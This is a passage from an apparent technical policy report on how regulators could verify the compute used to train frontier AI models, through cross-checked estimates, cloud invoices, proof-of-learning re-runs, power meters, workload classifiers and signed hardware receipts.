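Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare estimates made by different methods. The provider supplies an architecture-based total and a hardware-based total, and the regulator can calculate a third from energy use. Suppose a run used 10 GWh, and each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kW. The chips then ran for a combined 7.1 million hours or so. At 40% of their BF16 peak, they would have performed about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

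Under the proposal, a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ twofold, mostly because utilisation is uncertain. The proposal has no rule for gaps between twofold and tenfold, although the regulator can ask the provider to justify each estimate and disclose the inputs.

Suppose a company reports one total honestly and understates the other. The auditor sees the ratio that honest estimates would have had, which could be anything from 0.5 to 2, multiplied by the understatement.

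| Understatement of one total | Ratio the auditor sees | Above 2? | Above 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5–2 | No | No |
| 2 times | 1–4 | Sometimes | No |
| 3 times | 1.5–6 | Sometimes | No |
| 5 times | 2.5–10 | Always | No |
| 10 times | 5–20 | Always | Sometimes |
| 25 times | 12.5–50 | Always | Always |

An auditor using a tenfold limit will never catch an understatement of up to fivefold, and can miss one of nearly twentyfold. A company with a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would only have to understate it by a little more than threefold to appear below the EU's threshold, so the limit is too loose for most of the cases a regulator would worry about.

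A misreport of that size could look like an inefficient training run such as Beam's, where assuming 50% utilisation makes the hardware-based total nearly three times too high. An auditor therefore shouldn't accuse a company because of a threefold gap alone, but shouldn't ignore the gap either.

An auditor with the underlying inputs can use a much tighter limit. If the expanded uncertainty is 5% for the architecture-based total and 25% for the hardware-based total, and the errors are independent, the difference between the totals has an uncertainty of about 25%. A gap of 40% would therefore need an explanation.

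Agreement between the totals is harder to interpret. Annex XI lets a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption calculate it from the computational resources it used, and MFU is calculated from the operation count. All three totals may therefore be the same figure in different forms. Even if the company recorded tokens, chip-hours and energy separately, the auditor gets all three from the company, and the totals would agree just as closely if the company understated them all by the same factor. Erben and colleagues accept that the test can't detect fraudulent reporting.

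Financial auditors deal with this problem by asking a client's bank to confirm the balance directly. An employee who has seen the real logs could similarly confirm a compute figure, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers. The cloud provider is a more routine source of confirmation.

### Cloud providers' records

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record the type and number of chips, hours of use, power use and network traffic for billing and maintenance. Ansari classifies these records as a source regulators could use now.

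Invoices give an upper bound on the size of a training run. Suppose they show 8,192 H100s rented for 60 days. At their full BF16 speed, the chips could have performed 4.2 × 10^25 operations, or 1.7 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. If the developer reports a run of 9.8 × 10^24 operations and says the remaining time went to experiments and serving customers, an auditor can't use the invoices to disprove it.

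The bound is more useful when it is low. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes at least 1.4 million H100-hours, even at the FP8 peak. A developer that rented only a million hours can't have crossed it on those chips, whatever its utilisation. An invoice could therefore be a complete defence for a small company accused of training a large model, as long as the company had no other chips and didn't start from someone else's weights.

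More detailed records can narrow the range. A classifier can use data on power, network traffic and chip activity to try to tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on operators trying to evade them. Identifying a job as training also doesn't establish which model it was for.

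One cloud provider's records also leave out chips that the developer owns or rented elsewhere. The records could be hard to get too, because Article 91 is addressed to the model's provider, not to the company that rents out the chips, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to prove compliance. The Commission could probably get much of the same benefit by using Article 91 to ask developers for their invoices and inviting the cloud providers to confirm them.

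This only works if the cloud company is independent of the developer. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so the same company produces both the usage records and the compute figure. Microsoft and Amazon also develop models and rent out chips. Even where the companies are separate, the cloud provider may have invested in its customer, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. An auditor can still compare an integrated company's internal billing with its training logs, which may reveal honest mistakes but is much less useful for detecting fraud.

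### Re-running part of the training

Training is a calculation, so a verifier can repeat it. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run, which Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives as one reason why full re-runs are unworkable. A cheaper method comes from Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who wanted to help a developer prove that it had trained a disputed model. The verifier repeats only a sample of the work:

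1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of all the model's parameters at that moment. It also records the settings and which data it used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. The developer calculates a hash of each checkpoint and gives it to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, so the developer can't quietly replace a checkpoint later.
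3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints.
4. The developer hands over the data and the checkpoints at both ends of each chosen segment, and the verifier checks them against the hashes.
5. The verifier trains the model from the first checkpoint on the same data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

In *SciCheck* (2026), a recent version of the method, the verifier draws the segments at random only after the developer has committed to the hashes, so the developer can't know in advance which parts of its record the verifier will examine.

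*SciCheck* measures the difference between the two results as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

Here w is the set of parameters at the start of the segment, w′ is the developer's result and ŵ is the verifier's. The top of the fraction is the distance between the two results, and the bottom is how far the parameters moved during the re-run. If the parameters moved by 100 units and the two results are 0.5 apart, e is 0.5%.

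### Why the results don't match exactly

An honest re-run rarely gives e = 0, because chips round their results and don't always add numbers in the same order. In FP32, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, since the format has too few digits to store the difference. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A training run contains a huge number of such additions, and each update starts from the slightly different result of the one before.

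The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. In *SciCheck*, the verifier re-runs segments of its own training and multiplies the largest error by a safety margin to set the tolerance, which cannot fall below a fixed minimum. If honest segments differ by up to 0.4% and the margin is 3, the tolerance is 1.2%. A tighter tolerance would catch more false records but also reject more honest developers. Short segments help because rounding differences have less time to grow. Different chips or software could increase the differences, so the verifier should calibrate on the developer's set-up.

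### What a sample costs and what it can miss

Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and 5% of them are false. A random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, re-running 59 segments would take 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or about 66 days on a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation.

Dividing the same run into 10,000 segments would cut this to under a week, because each segment is a tenth as long. But the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. Resuming training exactly from a checkpoint requires the parameters and the running averages that determine the size of each update. These amount to three 32-bit numbers per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. A thousand checkpoints would take up 4.9 petabytes, and ten thousand would take up 49 petabytes.

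Random samples often miss isolated problems. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, a sample of 59 segments has a 5.9% chance of including it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore suggests tests that take little compute, so that a verifier can apply them to every segment, and cites work by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud.

"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data", a 2023 paper on proof-of-training-data, uses the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier can run a checkpoint on the data that the developer claims to have used just before saving it and look for this improvement. Each test needs only forward passes on a sample of the text, so it takes far less compute than repeating the training.

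Researchers have published attacks on some proof-of-learning schemes. Choi and colleagues reported that their tests caught all the attacks known at the time, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for more work to assess such claims and make the proofs more robust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes further constraints on what counts as a valid record. For example, the checkpoints should improve at about the rate scaling laws predict, and consecutive segments should belong to the same run.

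### Does a valid record establish the total?

Jia and colleagues originally wanted to help a developer defend its ownership of a model by proving that it did at least a certain amount of work, but a regulator checking a threshold needs to know that the developer did no more than it reported.

A complete record can help confirm the figure for pre-training. If the record starts from random parameters and each segment leads to the next until the final model, it accounts for all the updates that produced the model. When the segments have equal length and design, the verifier can count the operations in those it re-runs and scale up to a total for the whole run that doesn't depend on the developer's own count. But if the record starts from already trained parameters, the earlier compute is missing.

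Compute that doesn't update the parameters is harder to verify. By re-running the training, an auditor can see which private synthetic text the model trained on, but not how many other samples the developer generated and discarded. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate those discarded samples. The same problem arises with the answers a model generates in reinforcement learning.

Repeating the generation would be difficult even with complete records. A tiny rounding difference can change one token, and everything the model writes after it may then differ. The verifier would need a statistical test instead of a direct comparison of the answers.

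Re-running also requires access to the developer's most valuable secrets, its parameters and training data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that agreements between countries use a data centre that both sides trust not to leak these secrets, but they call this "a tall order". They think physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. A domestic regulator's task is easier because it can impose confidentiality by law, as the EU already does for the experts it appoints. It would still need staff who could reproduce a frontier company's training set-up, and enough chips to run it.

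### Proofs that reveal nothing else

In principle, a developer could avoid handing over secrets by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a calculation was done correctly, which the verifier can check without seeing the private inputs. The developer could prove that its hidden parameters resulted from a stated number of training steps on hidden data, and a regulator could check the proof on an ordinary computer. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than the original calculation.

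*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that, for the operations it covers, generating a proof took 41–59 seconds for language models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second for a text of 512 tokens.

A forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^13 operations by the usual formula, and an H100 at 40% utilisation would finish it in about 0.03 seconds. If the 131-second proof covers one text of that length, proving the calculation takes roughly 4,000 times as long as doing it, although the two times may not refer to the same hardware. At 131 seconds per text, one prover would need about 16,000 years to prove only the forward passes for 2 trillion training tokens. The full training run would need 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2% of the EU's threshold.

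*zkLLMPoT* proves how well a finished model performs on a text that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the parameters. It also doesn't prove the training itself, because it leaves out the backward pass and the parameter updates. The proof therefore takes much less computation, but it contains no count of training operations, so two developers could prove the same performance after using very different amounts of compute.

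An auditor could still use such a proof to confirm the loss of checkpoints saved at several points in a run, without seeing the parameters, and then check whether the loss curve fits the declared compute. This check would be rough, because better data and algorithms also lower the loss.

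## Can power meters and other sensors measure compute?

When an auditor compares tokens, chip-hours and energy use, all three figures usually come from the developer. A meter on the power cable would give the auditor one independent figure, because it doesn't rely on the operator's software. Every operation uses energy, so the auditor could use the reading to estimate compute. In small experiments with ordinary training, such estimates were typically within 10–15% of the true total. But energy per operation varies so much that power readings alone can't rule out a large amount of hidden work.

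### From watts to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, model a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P0

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P0 is the overhead, meaning the power that goes to leakage, cooling and other things besides arithmetic. If r and P0 stay constant for T seconds, the total energy is E = rC + P0T, where C is the number of operations. Rearranging gives

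C = (E − P0T) / r

The meter supplies E, but the verifier has to find r and P0 some other way.

A chip's circuits use energy mainly when they switch between 0 and 1. At a higher clock speed they switch more often, but the chip also completes more operations, so r changes only if the voltage does. The table shows how much four factors can change r on an NVIDIA A100. Kimpson and colleagues measured the first three and estimated the fourth from typical voltages.

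| Factor | Why it matters | Highest r ÷ lowest r |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Wider numbers need more circuitry | 13.5 |
| Data values | Bits that stay the same cause less switching | 1.88 |
| Memory use | Fetching numbers from further away takes more energy | 1.04 |
| Voltage | Energy rises with the square of the voltage | About 1.5 |

The memory figure is low because the test used large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times. Fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, so main memory would account for a larger share of the energy in work that reuses its data less, such as generating text.

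Data values affect a chip's power draw even though they don't change the operation count. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power multiplying matrices of random values than multiplying matrices of the same size with fixed values. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022), the source of that test, found that power depends less on the values themselves than on how much they change from one row or column to the next.

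Suppose a meter shows an A100 drawing 300 W, of which 80 W is overhead and 220 W goes to arithmetic. For FP16, Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation, r, at between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). If the verifier knows the chip is working in FP16, it is therefore performing between 1.0 and 2.0 × 10^14 operations per second. If the verifier doesn't know the format, r could be anywhere from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules, which gives a rate between 1.1 × 10^13 and 2.8 × 10^14. Both ranges come from uncertainty about r, so even a perfect meter wouldn't narrow them.

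### The V100 experiment

The verifier can estimate r if it can first observe similar work with known operation counts. An experiment published online in 2026 tried this on two linked V100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Its author trained language models of many shapes on random tokens and kept the 88 configurations in which both chips were busy at least 80% of the time. Each configuration ran ten times. A software tool calculated the true number of operations in each run from the sizes of the matrices.

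The author then calibrated an estimator on two thirds of the configurations, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The simplest version used only power. It subtracted a fixed overhead from the energy above the idle level and divided the result by a fixed energy per operation, much as in the formula above. Its median error was 12.9%. Adding memory activity and traffic between the chips to this linear model raised the error to 15.1%. A small neural network that used all three signals and the length of the run had a median error of 10.4%.

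Half the errors were larger than the median of 10.4%. If the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the standard uncertainty is about 15% and the expanded uncertainty is about 31%, close to the EU's 30% margin if that margin is read as a 95% interval. The power-only model would have an expanded uncertainty of about 38%. Observing a run for longer might not help much, because an error in the estimated energy per operation for a model design would persist throughout the run.

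All the runs used FP16, so they left out the largest source of variation in r. Workloads meant to mislead the estimator raised the median error to about 25% in the most effective set of tests, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. The neural network was the most accurate on cooperative runs but also the easiest to mislead.

The experiment read the chips' own power sensors through NVIDIA's software, which an operator could alter, rather than using an independent meter. Even without tampering, these sensors can be inaccurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA chips, some of them against an external meter, and found errors of about 5%, or 35 W on a chip drawing 700 W. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time, so it could miss large changes. For one short program on an A100, the reported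 power ranged from 80 to 200 W.

External meters are far more accurate than built-in sensors. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) describes one connected to a server with four H100s, with an error limit of 0.07% plus 0.04% of its measuring range. If a verifier used a similar meter, certified and sealed as electricity meters are, almost all the remaining uncertainty would come from converting energy into operations.

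### How much work a power reading can't exclude

Kimpson and colleagues wanted a limit that would hold even if the operator was trying to hide something. The scenario assumes that the operator has declared some work and the verifier has confirmed that it ran. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the amount of additional work the chip could have done without the energy reading showing it, divided by the number of operations the chip could have performed at full speed in the declared format. If β is 0.1, the reading can't be used to rule out hidden work equal to a tenth of that full-speed total.

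Two things limit β. The first is energy. The verifier knows only a range for the energy per declared operation, so it has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced. The gap between the top and bottom of that range could have powered other operations, and so could the uncertainty in the overhead:

hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + overhead uncertainty] / r_hidden

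Here r_hidden is the lowest energy a hidden operation could have used. The second limit is time, because hidden work can use only the capacity that the declared work leaves free.

For an A100 with declared work in FP16, the worst case occurs when that work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. Uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work could then hide other work equal to 0.90 of capacity, and uncertainty about the overhead could hide another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The chip has time to do this much hidden work in the remaining 58% of the time because it can perform INT8 operations at twice its FP16 rate. That faster rate is also why β can be greater than 1.

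The figure of 1.16 is based on the assumption that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues then added three more conditions cumulatively.

| Condition | Effect on the calculation | β |
|---|---|---|
| Declared format confirmed | r for declared work is 1.10–2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| Verifier repeats the declared work under the same operating conditions | r for declared work is known to within 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
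| Hidden work resembles real language-model layers | Each hidden operation needs at least 2.53 picojoules, up from 0.51 | 0.071 |
| Chip was active throughout, so it can't have had the overhead of a cold chip | Overhead uncertainty falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Repeating the declared work narrows the bound because the verifier can measure the energy that work needs, which leaves much less energy unexplained. The next condition raises the minimum energy for hidden work. The original minimum of 0.51 picojoules was measured while multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful, so it is replaced with a measurement from a layer of a trained language model processing real text. The last condition excludes the lowest overhead readings, which came from a chip that hadn't started any work.

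No verifier could reach 0.059 today. Repeating the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage the operator's chip ran at, and Kimpson and colleagues say nobody has a deployable way to observe these from outside. Without those two values, β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed, since circuits emit radio waves at the frequency they switch at, and the verifier could then look up the voltage for that chip. The third condition is an assumption about what the operator would want to compute, which no meter can check.

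The 1.16 figure may also be too pessimistic, because it combines the least favourable value of every input, and perhaps no real workload could have them all at once. In tests on real chips, Kimpson and colleagues produced pairs of runs that used the same energy but whose compute differed by up to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for that chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

In 30 days, 10,000 A100s could perform 8.1 × 10^24 FP16 operations. If the bound for one chip applied to all of them, a company that declared 3.4 × 10^24 operations could have performed another 9.4 × 10^24, bringing the total above the EU's threshold of 10^25. With a β of 0.059, the hidden work would be at most 4.8 × 10^23, and the total would stay well below the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues tested one chip model using its built-in energy counter, and haven't extended the bound to a whole facility. A meter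 at the building's supply would also measure the energy used by cooling and power conversion, which would make the overhead more uncertain.

### Why the two results are compatible

The typical error of 10–13% and the bound of 116% differ because they cover different ranges of energy per operation. The V100 estimator used an average derived from cooperative training runs and was tested on more runs of the same kind. Kimpson and colleagues considered every energy per operation that the hardware could plausibly have, including values that ordinary training would rarely produce.

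The two percentages also have different denominators, the operations in the run for the V100 errors and the chip's capacity for β. If declared work uses 42% of capacity, a β of 1.16 means the hidden work could be 2.8 times the declared work.

A regulator could therefore use a calibrated meter to catch honest mistakes, such as a developer's software counting three times the actual number of operations. A treaty body that expects deception would need β, or something like it, but β is currently too large to establish compliance.

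Even a perfect energy meter, like a counter on the chip, would count work that the EU's total leaves out, such as failed experiments and answering users' questions.

### Telling training from other work

Training repeats a regular cycle that most other work lacks, in which the chips run the forward and backward passes and then update the parameters. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, but several studies have since reported some.

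Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to separate training from other work using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They sampled these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, detecting 98.9% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work.

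These rates apply to 30-second windows, of which there are 2,880 in a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a chip that did no training would produce about 88 false alarms a day, although the errors would probably cluster in certain kinds of work. A monitoring system would therefore have to combine many windows before anyone investigated. The readings also pass through the operator's software, so Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on hardware that protects the readings from alteration. Accuracy fell when they tested disguised training.

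An external sensor avoids the problem of altered readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. In 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they distinguished training, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy. The most revealing part of training was the parameter update, when power dips briefly because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. This dip doesn't occur when the chip only runs a model. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one sample in 256, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

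Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded an H200 doing only permitted work, which was running a language model or sitting idle, and flagged anything that looked different. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Only about half an hour of the 8.8 hours involved running a model, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is very uncertain.

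This detector depends on complete and uncontaminated reference recordings. When Kimpson left out a type of permitted work, the detector usually flagged that work almost constantly, which made the problem obvious. When the recordings included training, the detector could miss training without any warning. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known training. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, because the detector reacted just as strongly to undeclared work unrelated to AI, such as plain matrix multiplication. The experiment used only one model, with 168 million parameters, on one chip.

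Network traffic can also help show whether chips are training a model. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips training a model together must keep exchanging the gradients they calculate, whereas chips answering separate users have much less to share. Rahman and Tajdari recognised at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, and they attribute this partly to the traffic between chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that newer ways of distributing training could make network traffic a less reliable signal.

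### Watching a whole data centre

Putting a probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so a verifier would probably prefer a few meters on the building's main supply. Large training runs can be visible in those meters' readings. Scher and Thiergart cite Meta's report that training Llama 3.1 405B made the data centre's power use fluctuate by tens of megawatts, because thousands of chips started and stopped calculating at the same moment.

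Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this cycle, which repeats about once a second in their model. The detector tracks the cycle even as it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings of ordinary training, it detected at least 96% of runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, but combining the evidence over 24 hours reduced the total to 3 in 2,000 simulated days.

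The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading should average the power over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detection rate fell to about a third because each average covered roughly one full cycle, so the peaks and dips canceled out.

All of these recordings were simulated. The model of training power draws on published measurements, but the model of ordinary AI use is the study's own and hasn't been checked against a real data centre. Other machines with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced a cycle that repeated 0.31–0.45 times a second whenever the load varied.

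Some data centres may also install batteries or similar equipment to protect the electricity grid from these swings. This would flatten the signal at the main supply, but the verifier could place its meter between that equipment and the chips. Even with a clear signal, the detector would find only the rhythm of training, which can be the same for a run of 9 × 10^24 operations as for one of 1.1 × 10^25.

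## What can a chip attest about the work it did?

A chip can count operations as it performs them, whereas a power meter only allows them to be estimated from the energy they used. A chip can also sign a statement with a secret key, so that an outsider can confirm which chip the statement came from. NVIDIA's current chips use such signatures to prove their chip model and which firmware (built-in control software) they run. No product on the market appears to sign a count of operations, and the most detailed proposal for one is still largely unbuilt.

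### How attestation works

A digital signature uses two matching keys. The private key creates the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it but can't create a new one. In attestation, the private key stays inside the chip, in a protected part called the root of trust. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, lists the steps for the company's Hopper chips, and Ansari describes where the key comes from. Put together, the process is:

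1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the chip. A certificate, signed by NVIDIA, links the matching public key to that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. It also records hashes of what it loads.
3. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the hashes into a report and signs it.
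5. The verifier follows the certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA's own root certificate and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hashes with the values that NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware.

The nonce stops an operator from reusing an old report. If the verifier sends 48213 and the report contains 90577, the chip signed the report for a different request.

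### Signatures and calibration

A certificate chain and the chain of calibrations behind an electricity meter both lead step by step to a reference that people already trust. Each calibration passes on a measured quantity and adds some uncertainty, but a certificate only confirms that a key belongs to a particular device. If a chip's counter reads 2% high, the chip will sign the wrong total and the signature will still be valid. Without a signature, the operator could change even a calibrated counter's reading once it has left the chip.

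A regulator would need both type approval and attestation. Once a laboratory had type-approved a counter and published the hash of its firmware, attestation could show that all 8,192 chips in a cluster were the approved model and ran that firmware. Without attestation, somebody would have to inspect each chip.

### What NVIDIA's chips sign today

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verifier can learn from an attestation report. The latest version has 31 detailed claims, many of them about whether certificates are valid. The table groups the ones that matter most for a compute audit.

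| Subject | Examples | Use in a compute audit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hardware model, unique device number | Confirms the type of chip and prevents counting one chip twice |
| Firmware | Version numbers, match with reference hashes | Shows whether the chip runs an approved version |
| Configuration | Secure start-up on or off, debugging on or off, links to network switches | Shows whether the protections were active |
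| Freshness | Match with the verifier's nonce | Shows that the report isn't an old one |
| Operations performed | None | None |

The documentation calls the hashes "measurements", which can mislead anyone from metrology. In NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the first two "measurements" for one network chip are a firmware version number and a 64-byte hash, neither of which is a quantity of work.

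These claims could supply some of the inputs to the hardware-based formula. Device numbers give the number of chips, the chip model gives the peak rate for a known number format, and repeated challenges would show roughly how long each chip was switched on. But the claims don't cover utilisation, which caused most of the uncertainty in the earlier budget for a regulator with rough data.

NVIDIA developed attestation for confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's model and data so that even the owner of the data centre can't read them. Ansari thought the technology was unsuitable for full training runs because it didn't support work spread over several GPUs. That limit is disappearing. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 is the first platform to extend confidential computing to a whole rack, covering its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them.

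A cluster of 10,000 chips would fill 139 such racks. NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a talk in June on a solution that covers several machines and the problems that remain. Suppliers implement attestation inconsistently, and verifiers need a way to bind separate components together so that a valid attestation from one device can't be used for another. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes encryption and device attestation for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but no signed record of how much they computed.

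NVIDIA sells a service called Fleet Intelligence that reports GPU utilisation, power draw and memory traffic, but according to Converge Digest, a program on the operator's own server collects these readings. The service also attests that the chips are genuine, but that doesn't prove that every reading the program reports is accurate.

### Two partial routes to a signed count

The H100 already has internal counters for operations, so the cheapest solution would be for the chip to sign their readings. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined operator. NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and they are accessible through the firmware. Signed readings might still be good enough for a cooperative company that wants to prove its compute figure to a domestic regulator.

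A developer can also obtain signatures on the software it ran. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a model was trained. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that the machine first loads, and another key signs the code and data that follow. An auditor with the full logs could then work out the number of operations, which amounts to an architecture-based estimate with signed inputs. However, the auditor would see the developer's code and data, and the developer could also run other software that leaves no such record.

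### The FlexHEG proposal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let the hardware count the compute used while keeping the details of the work private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small, separate "guarantee processor" to every AI chip, which monitors the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure around both chips protects them from interference.

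Whenever an accelerator produces an intermediate result, such as a set of gradients or part of the model's weights, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt for the operations used to produce it. The next chip's processor adds that chip's operations and passes the receipt on. By the end of training, the receipts trace back to the initial random weights, and the operations they record add up to the model's training compute.

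The developer doesn't have to publish the details. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 operations, their processors could combine the receipts into one for 9 × 10^24, or into a statement that the total was below 10^25.

### Double counting on two chips

Chips that train a model together keep exchanging results, so the same work can reach a chip several times. If each receipt held only a total, the chip would add that work again each time. Petrie and Aarne avoid this with a log that lists every chip separately:

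1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory.
2. The guarantee processor creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor sends its whole log first.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips that are new to it. For a chip already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

If A(i) and B(i) are the counts for chip i in the logs of chips A and B, then after B sends data to A,

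new A(i) = max(A(i), B(i))

and the compute behind A's data is the sum of these counts over all chips. The table follows a toy run. Its first three steps use Petrie and Aarne's own numbers, and the last column shows what happens if each chip keeps a single total and adds whatever total it receives.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Sum of log | Single total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | Empty | 2,000 | 2,000 |
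| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

The chips performed 3,500 operations, as recorded in the log. The single total is already more than twice that, and it would soon become useless. If two chips each did one unit of work per step and then swapped results, the single total would reach 2,046 units after ten steps, when the chips had actually done 20.

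The logs are small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Petrie and Aarne allow 16 bytes for a session number and 12 bytes for a count, which is enough for totals up to about 8 × 10^28, so a log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

### What the receipts would count

The log adds up local counts, so it can't be more accurate than they are. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can get a local count from the chip's counters, from the instructions it receives or from its power use. These sources differ a lot in quality, and power-based estimates had typical errors of 10–15% even in cooperative tests. To check that a chip did the declared work, the guarantee processor could repeat a random part of it. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to keep up with one of the 192 computing cores on a Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's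 capacity.

The receipts also use their own definition of training compute, which is all the work that could have influenced the result. If a chip answers users' questions in the morning and joins a training run in the afternoon without a restart, the morning's operations count too. Recomputed activations also count, although the EU lets providers leave them out. Overcounting is the safer error when checking whether a run exceeds a threshold, and restarting chips between jobs would remove some of it.

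The method suits synthetic data and reinforcement learning fairly well. A chip that generates ten answers, discards nine and sends the last one to the training chips would report the work for all ten, as the European Commission's guidelines require. But if it discards all ten, it sends nothing to the training chips, so its work never enters the log. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts at generating reasoning as a possible gap of this kind.

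Data from outside the cluster is a larger problem, because it may contain the results of earlier computation. The guarantee processor could record a hash of all incoming data, and an auditor could later confirm where the data came from. Petrie and Aarne also suggest making outside data wait for months before a chip may use it. If each run were capped at 10^26 operations and the wait were three months, ten runs that each built on the last would take more than two years. The wait would also delay honest developers who want to train on recent text, so auditing the data seems more practical for ordinary regulation.

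### Enclosures, firmware and keys

A receipt can't be trusted if somebody can extract the key that signs it. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue for chips that attest their location, and the same applies to chips that attest a count. Researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of trusted hardware from major manufacturers.

The enclosure could be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see whether anyone has opened it, or tamper-responsive, so that it erases the keys if someone tries to open it. Petrie and Aarne think the simpler, tamper-evident kind is enough to verify past work, as long as inspectors visit. They counted four products with the highest rating under an American security standard for cryptographic devices. They think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures. AI chips are also harder to enclose than cryptographic processors,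 because they can give off 1,200 watts of heat.

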